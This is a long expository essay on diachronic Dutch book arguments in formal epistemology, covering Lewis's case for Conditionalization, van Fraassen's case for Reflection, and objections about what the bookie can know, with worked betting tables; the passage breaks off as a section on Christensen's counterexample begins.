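# Diachronic Dutch books for reflection, from clairvoyant bookies to polynomial-time traders

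## Credences, bets and trust in one's future beliefs

A diachronic Dutch book is a series of bets, made at two or more times, that together cost a person money whatever happens, even though each bet looked fair to her when she made it. Since the 1970s, philosophers have used these books to argue about how a rational person's beliefs should fit together over time. In the most disputed of these arguments, published in 1984, Bas van Fraassen concludes that a rational person must trust her own future degrees of belief. Many philosophers reject that conclusion but accept very similar arguments for other principles. Much of the disagreement is about how much the bookie, the imagined opponent who offers the bets, is allowed to know.

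### Beliefs as prices

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, usually interpreted as a price. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise. Someone whose credence in heads is 0.5 values that ticket at 50 cents. As Fuchs and Schack (2011) explain in *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence*, she regards buying and selling the ticket at that price as equally fair.

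Treating a person's betting prices as a measure of her beliefs is an idealization. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, Hájek mentions a person who needs a dollar for the bus home and will gamble at poor odds to get it, so her prices no longer track her beliefs. The arguments below depend on two assumptions that exclude such cases: the value of money to a person is proportional to its amount, and a dollar tomorrow is worth as much to her as a dollar today.

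A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the person's own credences, that together guarantee a loss. Zollman and Dorst (2024) give a simple example in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*. A person has credence 0.75 that a coin will land heads and credence 0.75 that it will land tails. A bookie sells her two tickets for 75 cents each, one that pays $1 if the coin lands heads and one that pays $1 if it lands tails. She pays $1.50 and gets back $1, so she loses 50 cents whichever way the coin lands. Philosophers call this a synchronic Dutch book because the bets all happen at one time.

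Her mistake was to break a law of probability. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) states three basic laws for credences: no credence is below 0; a claim that has to be true gets credence 1; and the credence that one or other of two incompatible claims is true equals the sum of the credences in each. Anyone whose prices break these laws is open to a Dutch book. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that if her prices obey the laws, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The argument needs this result because if obeying the laws didn't protect her from a guaranteed loss, the risk of one would give her no reason to obey them.

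The link between a possible loss and irrationality is less obvious. Most people never meet such a bookie, and anyone who did could decline to bet. The same prices of 0.75 would also give her a sure profit of 50 cents if a clumsy opponent bought both tickets from her. Hájek has pressed this symmetry elsewhere, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* discusses it at length. A common reply, which goes back to Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", is that the loss only illustrates a fault in the credences themselves. The two tickets together are worth exactly $1, because one of them must pay, yet she values the pair at $1.50. She has therefore put two prices on the same thing, which would be a fault even if there were no bookies.

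Quoting different prices to bookies doesn't solve her problem either. Suppose she rescales her two numbers to 0.5 and 0.5 before posting them. Zollman and Dorst argue that if she does this only with bookies, she avoids the test without correcting the fault. If she does it whenever she acts, her credence was 0.5 all along.

### Learning something new

Some bets are conditional. Before someone rolls a die, the bookie might offer a ticket that pays $1 if the number is a six, with the proviso that he refunds the price if the number is odd. The fair price for this ticket is the person's conditional credence in a six given an even number. To avoid a Dutch book, she has to set it by a ratio:

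P₀(A | E) = P₀(A and E) / P₀(E)

Here P₀ stands for her credences now, A for the claim that the die shows six, and E for the claim that it shows an even number. With a fair die the ratio is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3.

Now the die lands, and she learns that the number is even. What should she think about the six? Conditionalization is the rule that on learning E, and nothing more, her new credence in A equals her old credence in A given E:

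P₁(A) = P₀(A | E)

where P₁ stands for her credences after learning. So her credence in a six should rise from 1/6 to 1/3. The words "and nothing more" matter. If she also glimpses that the number is above three, then what she has learned is "four or six", and her credence should go to 1/2.

Conditionalization does not follow from the ratio above it, because every price in the ratio is one she posts today. Fuchs and Schack credit the philosopher Ian Hacking with noticing that nothing in a synchronic Dutch book ties today's conditional price to the price she will post tomorrow. To connect the two, the bookie has to trade with her on both days.

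Someone who trades on both days may change their mind in between. Fuchs and Schack describe an investor who buys 500 shares at $20 each, a price he regards as fair. Overnight his view of the market changes, and he sells at $18, which he now regards as fair. He has lost $1,000 without doing anything irrational. But if he had been certain on the first day that he would regard $18 as the fair price on the second, he would have been foolish to pay $20, and he could have seen this at the time. Fuchs and Schack therefore call a person incoherent over time only if the person can tell, when making the first bet, that the whole series will lose. Van Fraassen and the philosopher David Christensen call a diachronic Dutch book in this sense a "Dutch strategy".

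### Two forms of Reflection

The investor who foresees the price of $18 is out of step with his own later opinion. Van Fraassen's principle, Reflection, forbids this in general. In words: the present credence in A, given that the future credence in A will be r, is r. In symbols:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

The principle applies whenever the person gives positive credence to the claim that her future credence will be r. Someone who satisfies it treats her later self as an expert, as Briggs puts it. For example, conditional on being 70 percent confident of rain on Tuesday, her credence in rain on Monday is 70 percent.

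Reflection is easy to confuse with Conditionalization, which governs how an agent moves from old credences to new ones and which she can violate only by updating incorrectly. Reflection constrains only the credences she has on Monday, including those about what she will think on Tuesday, so she can violate it even if she never reaches Tuesday.

There is also a weaker principle, the expectation form of Reflection: the present credence in A equals the present expectation of the future credence in A. An expectation is an average in which each possible value counts in proportion to how likely she thinks it. The weaker principle follows from Reflection in two lines:

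P₀(A) = Σ P₀(P₁(A) = r) × P₀(A | P₁(A) = r)

P₀(A) = Σ P₀(P₁(A) = r) × r

The sums run over all the values r that her future credence might take. The first line uses ordinary probability theory to split A into cases according to her future credence and add them up. The second uses Reflection to replace the conditional credence with r. Glenn Shafer and Michael Goldstein had each arrived at conditions of this kind, and Fuchs and Schack derive theirs in this way.

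Zollman and Dorst illustrate the result with a person who is about to learn whether some claim F is true and gives it credence 0.5. Her credence in A will be 0.6 if she learns that F is true and 0.2 if she learns that it is false. Her credence in A today should therefore be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. She knows that her credence tomorrow will not be 0.4, but she should not expect it to go up or down on average.

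Reflection implies the expectation form, but not conversely. With the same two possible futures and the same credence of 0.4, she might now be 0.5 confident of A given a future credence of 0.6, and 0.3 confident given a future credence of 0.2. Each pair of numbers still averages to 0.4, so the expectation form holds. Reflection fails in both cases, because she thinks her later self will overreact. Authors often use the same name for both principles (Zollman and Dorst use it for the weaker one), so it is worth checking which one an argument supports.

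Violating even the weaker form can be expensive. Zollman and Dorst imagine a person with credence 0.5 in heads who knows that tomorrow she will be certain of heads if the coin lands heads, and will still have credence 0.5 if it lands tails. Her expected future credence is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75, which is higher than her current 0.5. A bookie can exploit the gap with two bets. Today he pays her 25 cents for a ticket that pays him 50 cents on heads. Tomorrow he sells her a ticket that pays $1 on heads, at whatever price she then thinks fair.

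| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Today's ticket: bookie pays | 25 cents | 25 cents |
| Today's ticket: bookie collects | 50 cents | nothing |
| Tomorrow's ticket: bookie charges | $1 | 50 cents |
| Tomorrow's ticket: bookie pays out | $1 | nothing |
| Bookie's profit | 25 cents | 25 cents |

The profit is the difference between 0.75 and 0.5. Both she and the bookie had to know how her price would respond to the coin, but the bookie didn't have to look at it.

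### What the bookie may know

Losing bets to someone better informed is not a sign of irrationality. A bookie who has already seen a coin land can profit from a person whose credences in heads and tails are both 0.5. If it landed heads, he buys a ticket from her for 50 cents that pays $1 on heads. If it landed tails, he sells her the same ticket for 50 cents. She loses 50 cents either way, although there is nothing wrong with her credences. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) uses the same extreme case, a deceptive bookie who knows the outcomes in advance, to explain why a Dutch book that depends on the bookie's extra information does not seem to reveal any irrationality.

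Hájek points out that even this bookie has no fixed set of bets that beats her in every outcome. The ticket he buys when he sees heads would have lost him money on tails, so his advantage comes from choosing between two bets after seeing the result. With simultaneous bets, then, one can write down the whole set and check every outcome without considering the bookie. Bets spread over time are harder to check this way because a strategy contains instructions for later, such as "if her price has fallen, buy", and someone has to know at that point whether the price has fallen.

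This is why the bookie is usually allowed to know no more than the person does. Zollman and Dorst think this rule needs adjusting. They would require the two to share the same evidence, whatever each has concluded from it, and ask whether the person was in a position to foresee the loss. Suppose the coin lies heads up in front of her and she is looking straight at it, but her credence in heads is still 0.5. Forbidding the bookie to look would excuse the person for ignoring what she can see.

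The rule matters to the dispute over Reflection because some of the principle's best-known counterexamples involve forgetting. In one, by the philosopher William Talbott, a person is 99 percent sure that she had spaghetti last night, but expects that in a year she will have forgotten and will go by her habit of eating it one night in ten. It would be absurd for her to lower her confidence now. Yet a bookie can sell her a ticket that pays $1 if she had spaghetti for 99 cents today, and buy it back for 10 cents next year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher Hitchcock answers that the bookie may need information she no longer has to make this Dutch book. His answer deals with some counterexamples to Reflection but not all, and the remaining ones include some that involve no forgetting.

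There are four things about a person's credences that a bookie might know, and the arguments for the different principles call for different ones.

- **Her present credences.** These are enough for the book against credences of 0.75 in heads and 0.75 in tails. He reads the prices and trades.
- **Her rule for changing them.** He knows that if she learns E, her credence in A will move to such and such a number. The philosopher David Lewis's argument for Conditionalization gives the bookie this knowledge.
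- **Her future credences, once she holds them.** He waits until she posts a new price and then decides whether to trade. Van Fraassen's bets against people who violate Reflection need this, along with her present credences.
- **Her future credences in advance.** He knows today what she will think tomorrow, even if she has no idea. Such a bookie is prescient, or clairvoyant.

If she knows her own mind, a bookie with any of the first three has no advantage over her. She can read her own prices today, she knows her own policy if she has one, and tomorrow she will see her new prices as soon as he does. Advance knowledge of her credences does give him an advantage. In the earlier example, the investor's opinion of the shares fell overnight from $20 to $18, which he had not foreseen. A bookie who had foreseen it would have sold him 500 shares on the first day, bought them back on the second and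 made $1,000 with no risk, even though the investor had only changed his mind. If the bookie had foreseen a rise, he would have bought first and sold later.

So far the question has been which facts the bookie has, but he might also be better at working things out. Suppose a person has credence 0.6 in a complicated mathematical claim that is provable. The laws of probability require her to be certain of it, and a bookie who has found the proof can buy a $1 ticket on it from her for 60 cents, for a sure profit. Yet the two may have the same evidence, and she may have been reasonable to hesitate. Zollman and Dorst conclude that if a person cannot solve NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a fast general method, it tells us little that she loses to a bookie who can.

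The theory of logical induction limits the exploiter in this way. A logical inductor sets daily prices on mathematical sentences. *Math for AI safety* (2026) defines it by the property that no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit from those prices. A polynomial-time trader is a betting strategy whose orders for day n can be computed within a time bounded by some fixed power of n. Such a trader may miss a pattern in the prices because finding it would take too long. How much trust in her own future credences does a person still need if she only has to withstand opponents of this kind?

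## Lewis's bookie and the rule for changing beliefs

Lewis used a diachronic Dutch book to argue for Conditionalization, not Reflection. In *Why conditionalize?*, Lewis (1999) recalls writing the argument in 1972 as a course handout. He thought it was already well known but could not find it in print. Paul Teller published it in 1973 with credit to Lewis, and the handout itself was published in 1999. Van Fraassen defended Reflection in 1984 with a similar Dutch book, in which bets are also made on two different days.

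### The bets

A prospector will find out tomorrow whether a rock sample contains copper. Let E be the claim that it does, and A the claim that the site is worth mining. Her credence in E is 0.5, and her credence in A given E is 0.6. But she is wary of samples, so her rule is to adopt a credence of only 0.4 in A if she learns E, rather than the 0.6 that conditionalization requires.

A bookie who knows these numbers can proceed in three steps:

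1. Today he sells her a conditional ticket for 60 cents. It pays $1 if the site is worth mining, and he refunds the price if the sample contains no copper.
2. He waits until they both learn about the sample. If there is no copper, he gives her the 60 cents back and they are even.
3. If there is copper, he buys from her, for 40 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the site is worth mining.

When the sample contains copper, the payoffs of the two tickets cancel out. She has paid 60 cents and received 40, so she loses 20 cents whether or not the site is worth mining. When it doesn't, she breaks even.

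That is not yet a sure loss. To get one, the bookie adds a side bet today: for 10 cents he sells her a ticket that pays 20 cents if the sample contains copper. With a credence of 0.5 in E, she thinks this fair. Her gains and losses in cents are now:

| | Copper, worth mining | Copper, not worth mining | No copper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional ticket, bought for 60 | +40 | −60 | 0 |
| Ticket on A, sold for 40 | −60 | +40 | no trade |
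| Side bet on E, bought for 10 | +10 | +10 | −10 |
| Total | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, gives the general formula for her loss, which is the gap between her conditional credence and her new credence, multiplied by her credence in E. Here that is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 cents. If her rule had taken her to 0.8 instead of 0.4, the bookie would have reversed the two trades on A and kept the same side bet.

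Lewis explains the fault by comparing the conditional ticket with a plan to wait for the sample and buy an ordinary ticket on A only if there is copper. The ticket and the plan pay the same in every case. The prospector values the ticket at 60 cents, but under her own rule the plan would cost her 40. She has therefore put two prices on the same thing, and Ramsey's followers say the same about synchronic Dutch books. Briggs rejects the corresponding argument for Reflection but agrees that this Dutch book reveals incoherence.

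Skyrms had proved the converse in 1987. If the prospector obeys the laws of probability and conditionalizes, a bookie who trades on both days can achieve nothing that he couldn't achieve by trading only today, and her credences today protect her from a Dutch book made that way.

### What the bookie learns

Lewis lets the bookie learn whether E is true when the prospector does, but nothing more specific. If the bookie had also seen a confidential survey of the whole site, he could use it to beat her even if she conditionalized perfectly. Her loss would then prove nothing about her rule, just as losing a bet on a coin toss to a bookie who had already seen the coin land would prove nothing about it.

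E must also be everything that she learns, as in the earlier example of the die. Lewis published his handout partly because Teller's readers were unsure why a person should conditionalize on exactly her total new evidence. Suppose she discovers that the copper is high-grade. Her credence in A given high-grade copper was 0.9, but she moves only to 0.6, as if she had learned just that there was copper. A bookie with the same information can sell her a ticket conditional on high-grade copper for 90 cents and later buy it back for 60.

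The bookie has to know in advance what she might learn, too. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, points out that the possibilities must form a partition, meaning exactly one of them is true. If they overlap, a bookie can make a sure profit from someone who does conditionalize. Suppose copper is under exactly one of three plots, and the prospector gives each a credence of one third. A surveyor who knows the answer will name an empty plot, but never the middle one. If he names the north plot and she conditionalizes on "not north", her credence in the middle plot rises to one half, and the same happens if he names the south plot. So a bookie can buy a $1 ticket on the middle plot from her today for 33 cents and sell it back tomorrow for 50 cents.

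She can avoid this by conditionalizing on what the surveyor said, instead of only on what it implies about the plots. "He named north" and "he named south" do form a partition. If he chooses at random when the copper is in the middle, her credence in the middle plot stays at one third, as it should. Gallow concludes from cases of overlapping evidence that the Dutch book argument for Conditionalization is invalid. The argument's premises make the right response to evidence depend on what else one might have learned, whereas Conditionalization, as usually understood, makes it depend only on one's prior credences and the evidence one actually gets.

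### Knowing the direction of the error

The bookie sold the conditional ticket because he knew that the prospector would move to 0.4. If she had moved to 0.8 instead, he could have bought it back only at a loss of 20 cents. Lewis credits Mark Kaplan and Gilbert Harman with the objection that the bookie must know in advance whether her new credence will be too high or too low. Rescorla's *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* lists this knowledge as a separate assumption of Lewis's proof. To be sure of a profit, the bookie also needs some idea of the size of the error. If she moved to 0.55, she would lose only 5 cents on the main trades when there was copper, and the side bet would put her 5 cents ahead.

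The objection is awkward for Lewis because he has already said that a bookie who relies on knowing more than the agent proves nothing. If the bookie knows which way she will err and she doesn't know this herself, he seems to be relying on such knowledge.

If an agent knows her rule for changing beliefs, and it is not Conditionalization, the bookie can beat her using only what she knows herself. If she doesn't know how she will respond to the evidence, the Dutch book may fail, but Lewis replies that being unable to predict her own changes of belief is a different kind of irrationality.

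I'm not sure the second half of this reply is right, and nothing in the Dutch book supports it.

Gallow sets the argument out in numbered premises and has to add a separate premise that ideally rational people follow some rule for revising their beliefs, because someone who picked new credences at random would escape the book. Skyrms, who defends Lewis's theorem, also says it does not show that a person must have an updating rule.

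The reply is hardest to accept when a person has limited time to think. Suppose the prospector will receive twenty samples tomorrow, each with or without copper. There are 1,048,576 possible results, and she can't work out today what she would conclude from each. Tomorrow she will have one result and an hour to consider it. She may well arrive at a credence higher or lower than Conditionalization requires, and she can't say today which it will be. Maher (1992) gives a smaller example in *Diachronic Rationality*. A person may have no idea what the square root of 289 is, but expect to settle on a number if she thinks about it. She can't predict which number without doing the calculation.

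Lewis instead had in mind "a severely idealized, superhuman subject who runs no risk of mistaking his evidence" (quoted by Gallow). Lewis adds that this subject has already made every conceptual discovery. If that includes working out what every possible result would mean, a subject who still could not predict his own response would lack self-knowledge, and Lewis's charge is plausible. The prospector lacks only time, and it seems wrong to call her irrational for that.

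She can still be at fault if her errors are predictable. Suppose her notebooks show that she has always moved too little after finding copper. Both she and the bookie can use them to predict the direction of her next error, so a loss to him would count against her. But if she were equally likely to land on 0.4 or 0.8, and nothing in her records indicated which, a bookie who had to choose his side today would be as likely to lose 20 cents on the main trades as to win 20 cents. For people like her, Lewis's argument counts against departures from Conditionalization that she could have predicted, so it matters how much calculation the prediction is allowed to take.

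### Seeing the loss coming

If the prospector does know her rule, she can foresee the whole scheme, and Maher argues that she will therefore refuse the first bets. She knows that buying the conditional ticket and the side bet today will leave her 10 cents poorer, and she expects to break even if she declines. Isaac Levi had made the same point a few years earlier. Maher develops it against the Dutch book for Reflection and says that Lewis's argument fails for the same reason.

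She can decline and still have reported her credences accurately. Maher compares her to someone whose credence in rain is 0.5 but who refuses an even bet on it because she would pay tax on her winnings and could not deduct her losses. Like the tax, the offer she expects tomorrow gives her a reason to refuse a bet she would otherwise accept.

Skyrms answers that Maher has assumed, without reason, that the bookie will go home if she declines. Suppose he comes back when there is copper and offers 40 cents for a ticket on A, which she will accept under her rule. By her present credences, that ticket would be worth 60 cents if there were copper, so she expects to lose 20 cents in that case. Copper has probability 0.5, so declining today costs her 10 cents on average, the same as the sure loss from accepting.

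The bookie can break the tie by adding one cent to every trade in her favour. She makes two extra trades if she accepts today's bets, so accepting is now 2 cents better than declining. She accepts, knowing the bookie's plan, and loses 7 cents if there is copper and 8 if there isn't. The bookie also has a reason to come back. If he shares her present credences and conditionalizes, he will value the ticket at 60 cents and want to buy it for 41.

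Rabinowicz reports in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books* that Levi was not persuaded by the Reflection version of Skyrms's scenario. Levi replied that the person never chooses a worse option over a better one. Today she can only predict tomorrow's choice, not make it. Refusing every bet would leave her better off whatever happened, but that is not one of her options. Her losses are like a tax on her state of mind, and it is not irrational to be open to taxation.

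Rabinowicz responds by supposing that she could decide on the whole sequence today but considers each offer separately. She would still lose, even though she could have refused every offer. He thinks synchronic Dutch books work the same way, since their victims could also avoid the loss by considering all the bets together. On his view, both kinds of book show only what a person's credences must be like if she wants to be able to decide bet by bet.

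For Conditionalization, Skyrms has a more direct answer to Levi. If the prospector chooses her rule before she starts betting against a bookie who shares her credences and conditionalizes, she expects to lose nothing by choosing Conditionalization and to lose money by choosing any other rule. So she did have a better option, provided she could choose her rule. If she couldn't, Levi's comparison with a tax seems fair.

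Even then, Skyrms and Maher agree that she does not always have to conditionalize. In one of Maher's examples, a person can bet on a coin toss, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong. A man who has a 90 percent chance of knowing the result will tell her what he thinks, and she knows that she will believe him completely. If she conditionalized, her confidence in what he says would be only 0.9. She should still talk to him, because she expects to make 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2, or 70 cents, and without his advice she would not bet.

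### When the evidence is false

Lewis's ideal subject is never wrong about his evidence, but a prospector can mistake iron pyrites for copper ore. Suppose she and the bookie both make this mistake and become certain of E, which is false. The bookie then buys his ticket on A for 40 cents. When they discover the mistake, he refunds the conditional ticket and she loses 10 cents on the side bet. If the site is not worth mining, she keeps the 40 cents and finishes 30 cents ahead, so Lewis's bets no longer guarantee a loss.

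*An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* (Rescorla 2022) repairs the argument by changing the bet on the second day. The bookie now buys back a conditional ticket, which pays $1 if the site is worth mining and is void if the sample contains no copper. He makes this offer whatever the two of them have concluded about the sample. If she is certain that there is copper, her fair price is 40 cents. If she is certain that there is none, she expects the trade to be void and doesn't object to it. If there really is copper, she loses 20 cents on the two conditional tickets and makes 10 cents on the side bet. If there is none, both tickets are void and she loses 10 cents on the side bet. She therefore loses 10 cents overall in every case, even when they were both wrong about the sample.

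Rescorla also shows that a person who obeys the laws of probability and conditionalizes is safe from any book of this stronger kind. His later paper, *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization* (2023), extends both results to evidence with a prior probability of zero, such as an exact reading on a continuous scale.

The repair also reduces what the bookie has to know. Pettigrew (2020) points out in *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false* that Lewis's bookie needs different later bets for different new credences, while Rescorla's uses bets she would accept whatever her new credence. Rescorla's bookie makes the same offer on the second day whatever the sample shows, so he doesn't need to look at the sample or ask what she concluded from it. But he still has to know on the first day whether her rule will set her credence too high or too low, so the objection from Kaplan and Harman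 applies to him as much as to Lewis's bookie.

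## The bookie who waits to see the future credence

Lewis's bookie has to choose his side on the first day, so he must already know whether the prospector will end up too confident or not confident enough. The bookie in van Fraassen's Dutch book for Reflection, from his 1984 paper "Belief and the Will", doesn't need to know this because he writes the future credence into the terms of the first bet.

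### Three bets

Let A be some claim, and r a credence that a person might have in A tomorrow. The bets depend on r and on two of her present credences. One is her credence in A given that tomorrow's credence will be r:

n = P₀(A | P₁(A) = r)

The other is her credence that it will be r:

d = P₀(P₁(A) = r)

Reflection requires n to equal r. Suppose n is lower, because she thinks that a credence of r would be an overreaction. Briggs sets out the book in a form that comes to this:

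1. Today the bookie buys from her, for n dollars, a conditional ticket that pays $1 if A is true. She refunds the price if her credence tomorrow is anything other than r.
2. He also sells her a ticket today that pays r − n dollars if tomorrow's credence is r. Her credence in that is d, so the fair price is d(r − n).
3. Tomorrow, if her credence is r, he sells her an ordinary $1 ticket on A for r dollars. Otherwise he does nothing.

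She thinks each bet fair when she makes it. If her credence turns out to be r, the payoffs of the two tickets on A cancel, but she received n for one and paid r for the other, which leaves her r − n short. The side bet pays her r − n, but she paid d(r − n) for it, so she loses d(r − n) overall. If her credence turns out to be anything else, she refunds the conditional ticket, the third trade never happens, and she again loses the d(r − n) she paid for the side bet.

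If n is higher than r, the bookie swaps sides on the two A tickets and the side bet pays n − r. Her loss is therefore always d times the gap between r and n.

Christensen illustrates the book with a credence in rain. The person's present credence in rain, given that her later credence in rain will be 0.50, is only 0.25. Her credence that it will be 0.50 is 0.20. The formula gives a loss of 0.20 × 0.25, or 5 cents for every dollar that the rain tickets pay, so Christensen's sure loss of $2 corresponds to tickets that pay $40. The bookie gives her $10 for the conditional ticket and charges her $2 for a side bet that pays $10. If her later credence is 0.50, he sells her a rain ticket for $20. Her gains and losses in dollars are:

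| | Later credence 0.50, rain | Later credence 0.50, no rain | Any other later credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional ticket, sold for 10 | −30 | +10 | 0 |
| Side bet, bought for 2 | +8 | +8 | −2 |
| Rain ticket, bought for 20 | +20 | −20 | no trade |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 |

She can't avoid the loss by choosing her future credence. If she notices that she is heading for 0.50 and settles on 0.45 instead, the last column applies and she still loses $2.

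As Huttegger (2013) observes in *In Defense of Reflection*, this is formally the same as Lewis's book, with the claim "my credence in A will be r" in place of the evidence E. But the substitution changes what the bookie has to know. The prospector's ticket was conditional on finding copper, and its terms didn't specify what price she would set on the mine once she found some. Here the condition is itself a price, so once the bookie has picked r and asked her for n, he knows which is larger and therefore which side to take. Kaplan and Harman's objection to Lewis therefore doesn't apply.

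### Why d must be positive

Her loss is proportional to d, so she loses nothing if d is zero. She is then certain that her credence won't be r, and the ratio that defines n has a zero denominator. This means she has no conditional credence for the bookie to trade on and doesn't violate Reflection. Any positive d is enough for the bookie, who can make up for a small one by raising the stakes. If d is one in a million and the gap is 0.5, she loses 50 cents on tickets that pay $1 million. If she is certain that her credence will be r, d is 1 and she loses the whole gap.

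Van Fraassen's version of the principle, with this condition, doesn't apply to someone who spreads her expectations smoothly over all the numbers between 0 and 1, because she gives each exact number a probability of zero. Huttegger gives a more general version that does apply to her. A bookie can also get round the problem by betting on a range. Suppose her present credence in rain, conditional on her later credence being between 0.49 and 0.51, is 0.25. He buys a $1 rain ticket from her for 25 cents, conditional on that range. If she ends up inside it, he sells her a rain ticket at her new price, which is at least 49 cents, and makes at least 24 cents on the two trades. If he also sells her a side bet that pays 24 cents if she lands in the range, he is guaranteed at least the price of that bet, which is 24 cents times her credence that she will land there.

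Briggs adds that the person must still have a definite credence in A on the second day. Someone under anaesthetic that day will have no price to trade at.

### A ticket that pays her future credence

A simpler book is enough for the expectation form of Reflection. Suppose a person prices a $1 ticket on A at 30 cents. The bookie also asks her to price a second ticket that pays, in dollars, whatever her credence in A is tomorrow. If her credence tomorrow is 0.62, the ticket pays 62 cents.

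The fair price for this ticket is her present expectation of her future credence, which is 40 cents if she thinks 0.2 and 0.6 are equally likely. The expectation form requires the two tickets to have the same price today, but her prices differ by 10 cents.

Today the bookie buys the ticket on A from her for 30 cents and sells her the credence ticket for 40. Tomorrow he sells the ticket on A back to her at whatever price she then thinks fair. Call this price q. He also owes her q on the credence ticket, so his profit in dollars is:

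−0.30 + 0.40 + q − q = 0.10

He keeps 10 cents whether q is 0.2, 0.6 or a number she had never considered. It doesn't matter whether A is true either, because she has the ticket on A back. If she had priced the credence ticket below the ticket on A, he would have reversed every trade.

The credence ticket is a hedge. Without it, a bookie who bought A for 30 cents and waited would be speculating. He would make 30 cents if her price rose to 60 and lose 10 cents if it fell to 20. Once he has sold her the ticket, a fall in her price reduces what he owes her by exactly as much as it reduces what he gets for A.

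The hedge also protects people who merely change their minds. Someone who prices both tickets at 40 cents loses nothing to these trades, however far her opinion moves overnight. The investor whose valuation of his shares fell from $20 to $18 would likewise have lost nothing to this bookie if he had also priced a claim on his own next-day valuation at $20.

A bookie can also use the credence ticket against the person whose credence in heads was 0.5 and whose expected future credence was 0.75. The bookie can make 25 cents from her, the gap between those two numbers, without knowing how her price will respond to the coin, which Zollman and Dorst's bookie has to know.

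Van Fraassen's book is this one restricted to a single value of the future credence. The bookie buys a $1 ticket from her on "A is true and my credence tomorrow will be r", which she prices at n × d. He sells her a ticket that pays r dollars if tomorrow's credence is r, which she prices at r × d. Tomorrow, if her credence is r, he sells her a $1 ticket on A for r dollars, which covers what he owes her on the second ticket. His profit is d(r − n), as before.

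Adding up these restricted books over every possible r gives the credence-ticket book. Cases where she expects to be too confident can offset cases where she expects to be not confident enough, so the credence-ticket book can miss a violation of Reflection. For example, she might think future credences of 0.6 and 0.2 equally likely, while her present credence in A is 0.5 given the higher one and 0.3 given the lower. She would then price A and the credence ticket at 40 cents each, and the credence-ticket book would earn nothing. Her present conditional credence differs from the future credence by 0.1 in each case, so van Fraassen's bookie could make 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 cents, from each restricted book, and 10 cents by running both.

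Huttegger also quotes a weaker requirement from van Fraassen (1995), who by then was defending Reflection without Dutch books. A person's present opinion must only lie within the range of opinions she may come to hold. To exploit someone who breaks this rule, the bookie doesn't need a hedge. If she prices A at 30 cents and is certain that tomorrow's price will be between 40 and 60, he can buy from her today and sell back to her tomorrow.

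Michael Goldstein argued in this way before van Fraassen, in a 1983 paper that Maher credits alongside van Fraassen's work. Huttegger describes Goldstein's argument as the more general because it also covers estimates of quantities. The credence ticket extends to quantities too. If a person would pay $12 for a contract worth $1 for every millimetre of rain next week, and $15 for one that pays whatever price she puts on the rain contract tomorrow, the same three trades cost her $3.

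### Reading a credence without predicting it

The three bookies need different information on each day. The entries for Lewis's bookie follow Rescorla's list of what that book assumes.

| | What he knows today | What he finds out tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis's bookie | Her present credences, and whether her rule will set her credence in A too high or too low if she learns E | Whether E is true |
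| Van Fraassen's bookie | Her present credences n and d, for an r of his choice | Whether her credence in A is r |
| The bookie with a credence ticket | Her present prices for A and for the credence ticket | Her new price for A |

Neither of the bookies who target Reflection knows today what the agent's credence will be, what evidence will change it, or whether she follows any rule. This matters for people with limited time to think. The prospector who expects twenty samples tomorrow can't say in advance whether she will respond too strongly or too weakly, so she may escape Lewis's book. But she can still have an opinion today about how far to trust the credence she arrives at. If her credence today is only 0.7 on the supposition that tomorrow's will be 0.8, and she thinks she might well end up at 0.8, van Fraassen's bookie can make his first two bets.

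A bookie who could predict her new price wouldn't need a hedge, and he would beat people who satisfy Reflection as easily as people who don't.

The loss is sure only if van Fraassen's bookie reads the agent's new credence correctly, and Rescorla argues that this is already too much to assume. Suppose that in the rain example her credence reaches 0.50, but the bookie thinks it hasn't and never offers the third bet. If the day stays dry, she gains $10 on the conditional ticket and $8 on the side bet, and finishes $18 ahead.

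The natural reply is that she will know her own credence tomorrow, so it is fair to let the bookie know it too. Rescorla denies that people know their own minds so reliably. A defence attorney may be confident that his client is guilty and yet convince himself that he isn't confident. Most people also couldn't tell a credence of exactly 0.50 from a slightly different one, although bets on a range of credences would allow for errors that small.

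Rescorla then shows that a person can violate Reflection and still be safe from a sure loss if she obeys the laws of probability and conditionalizes. Here "sure loss" has the demanding sense from Rescorla's repair of Lewis's book: she must lose even in cases where she and the bookie are both certain of something false. Suppose a faulty brain scan convinces both of them that her credence in rain is now 0.50, and conditionalizing on that changes her credence to 0.25. The bookie offers her the $40 rain ticket for $20, but she refuses because she thinks it is worth $10. Rescorla admits that this would be a strange way to learn something, but the theorem also covers ordinary evidence.

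I think this objection is strong against a bookie who has to detect a state of mind, but weaker against one who reads a price. In one of Zollman and Dorst's versions, the person posts her prices on a board and the bookie acts only on those. The terms of the bets can then refer to the posted price, which is much harder to misread than a credence. The credence-ticket book is especially robust here, because the same number settles the ticket and sets its sale price, so it cancels out whatever its value.

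The drawback of this reply is that the argument now directly shows only that her present price for A should match the price she expects to post tomorrow. To conclude that she should trust her future credences, we must also assume that she will post them accurately, which Zollman and Dorst make an explicit condition of their version.

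## Christensen's prescient bookie and the married couple

Van Fraassen's Dutch book works just as well against people who have good reason to distrust their future beliefs, which is a problem even if the bookie reads every credence correctly. Christensen made this objection in a 1991 paper, "Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs", using an imaginary drug called LSQ.

### The drug and the Messiah

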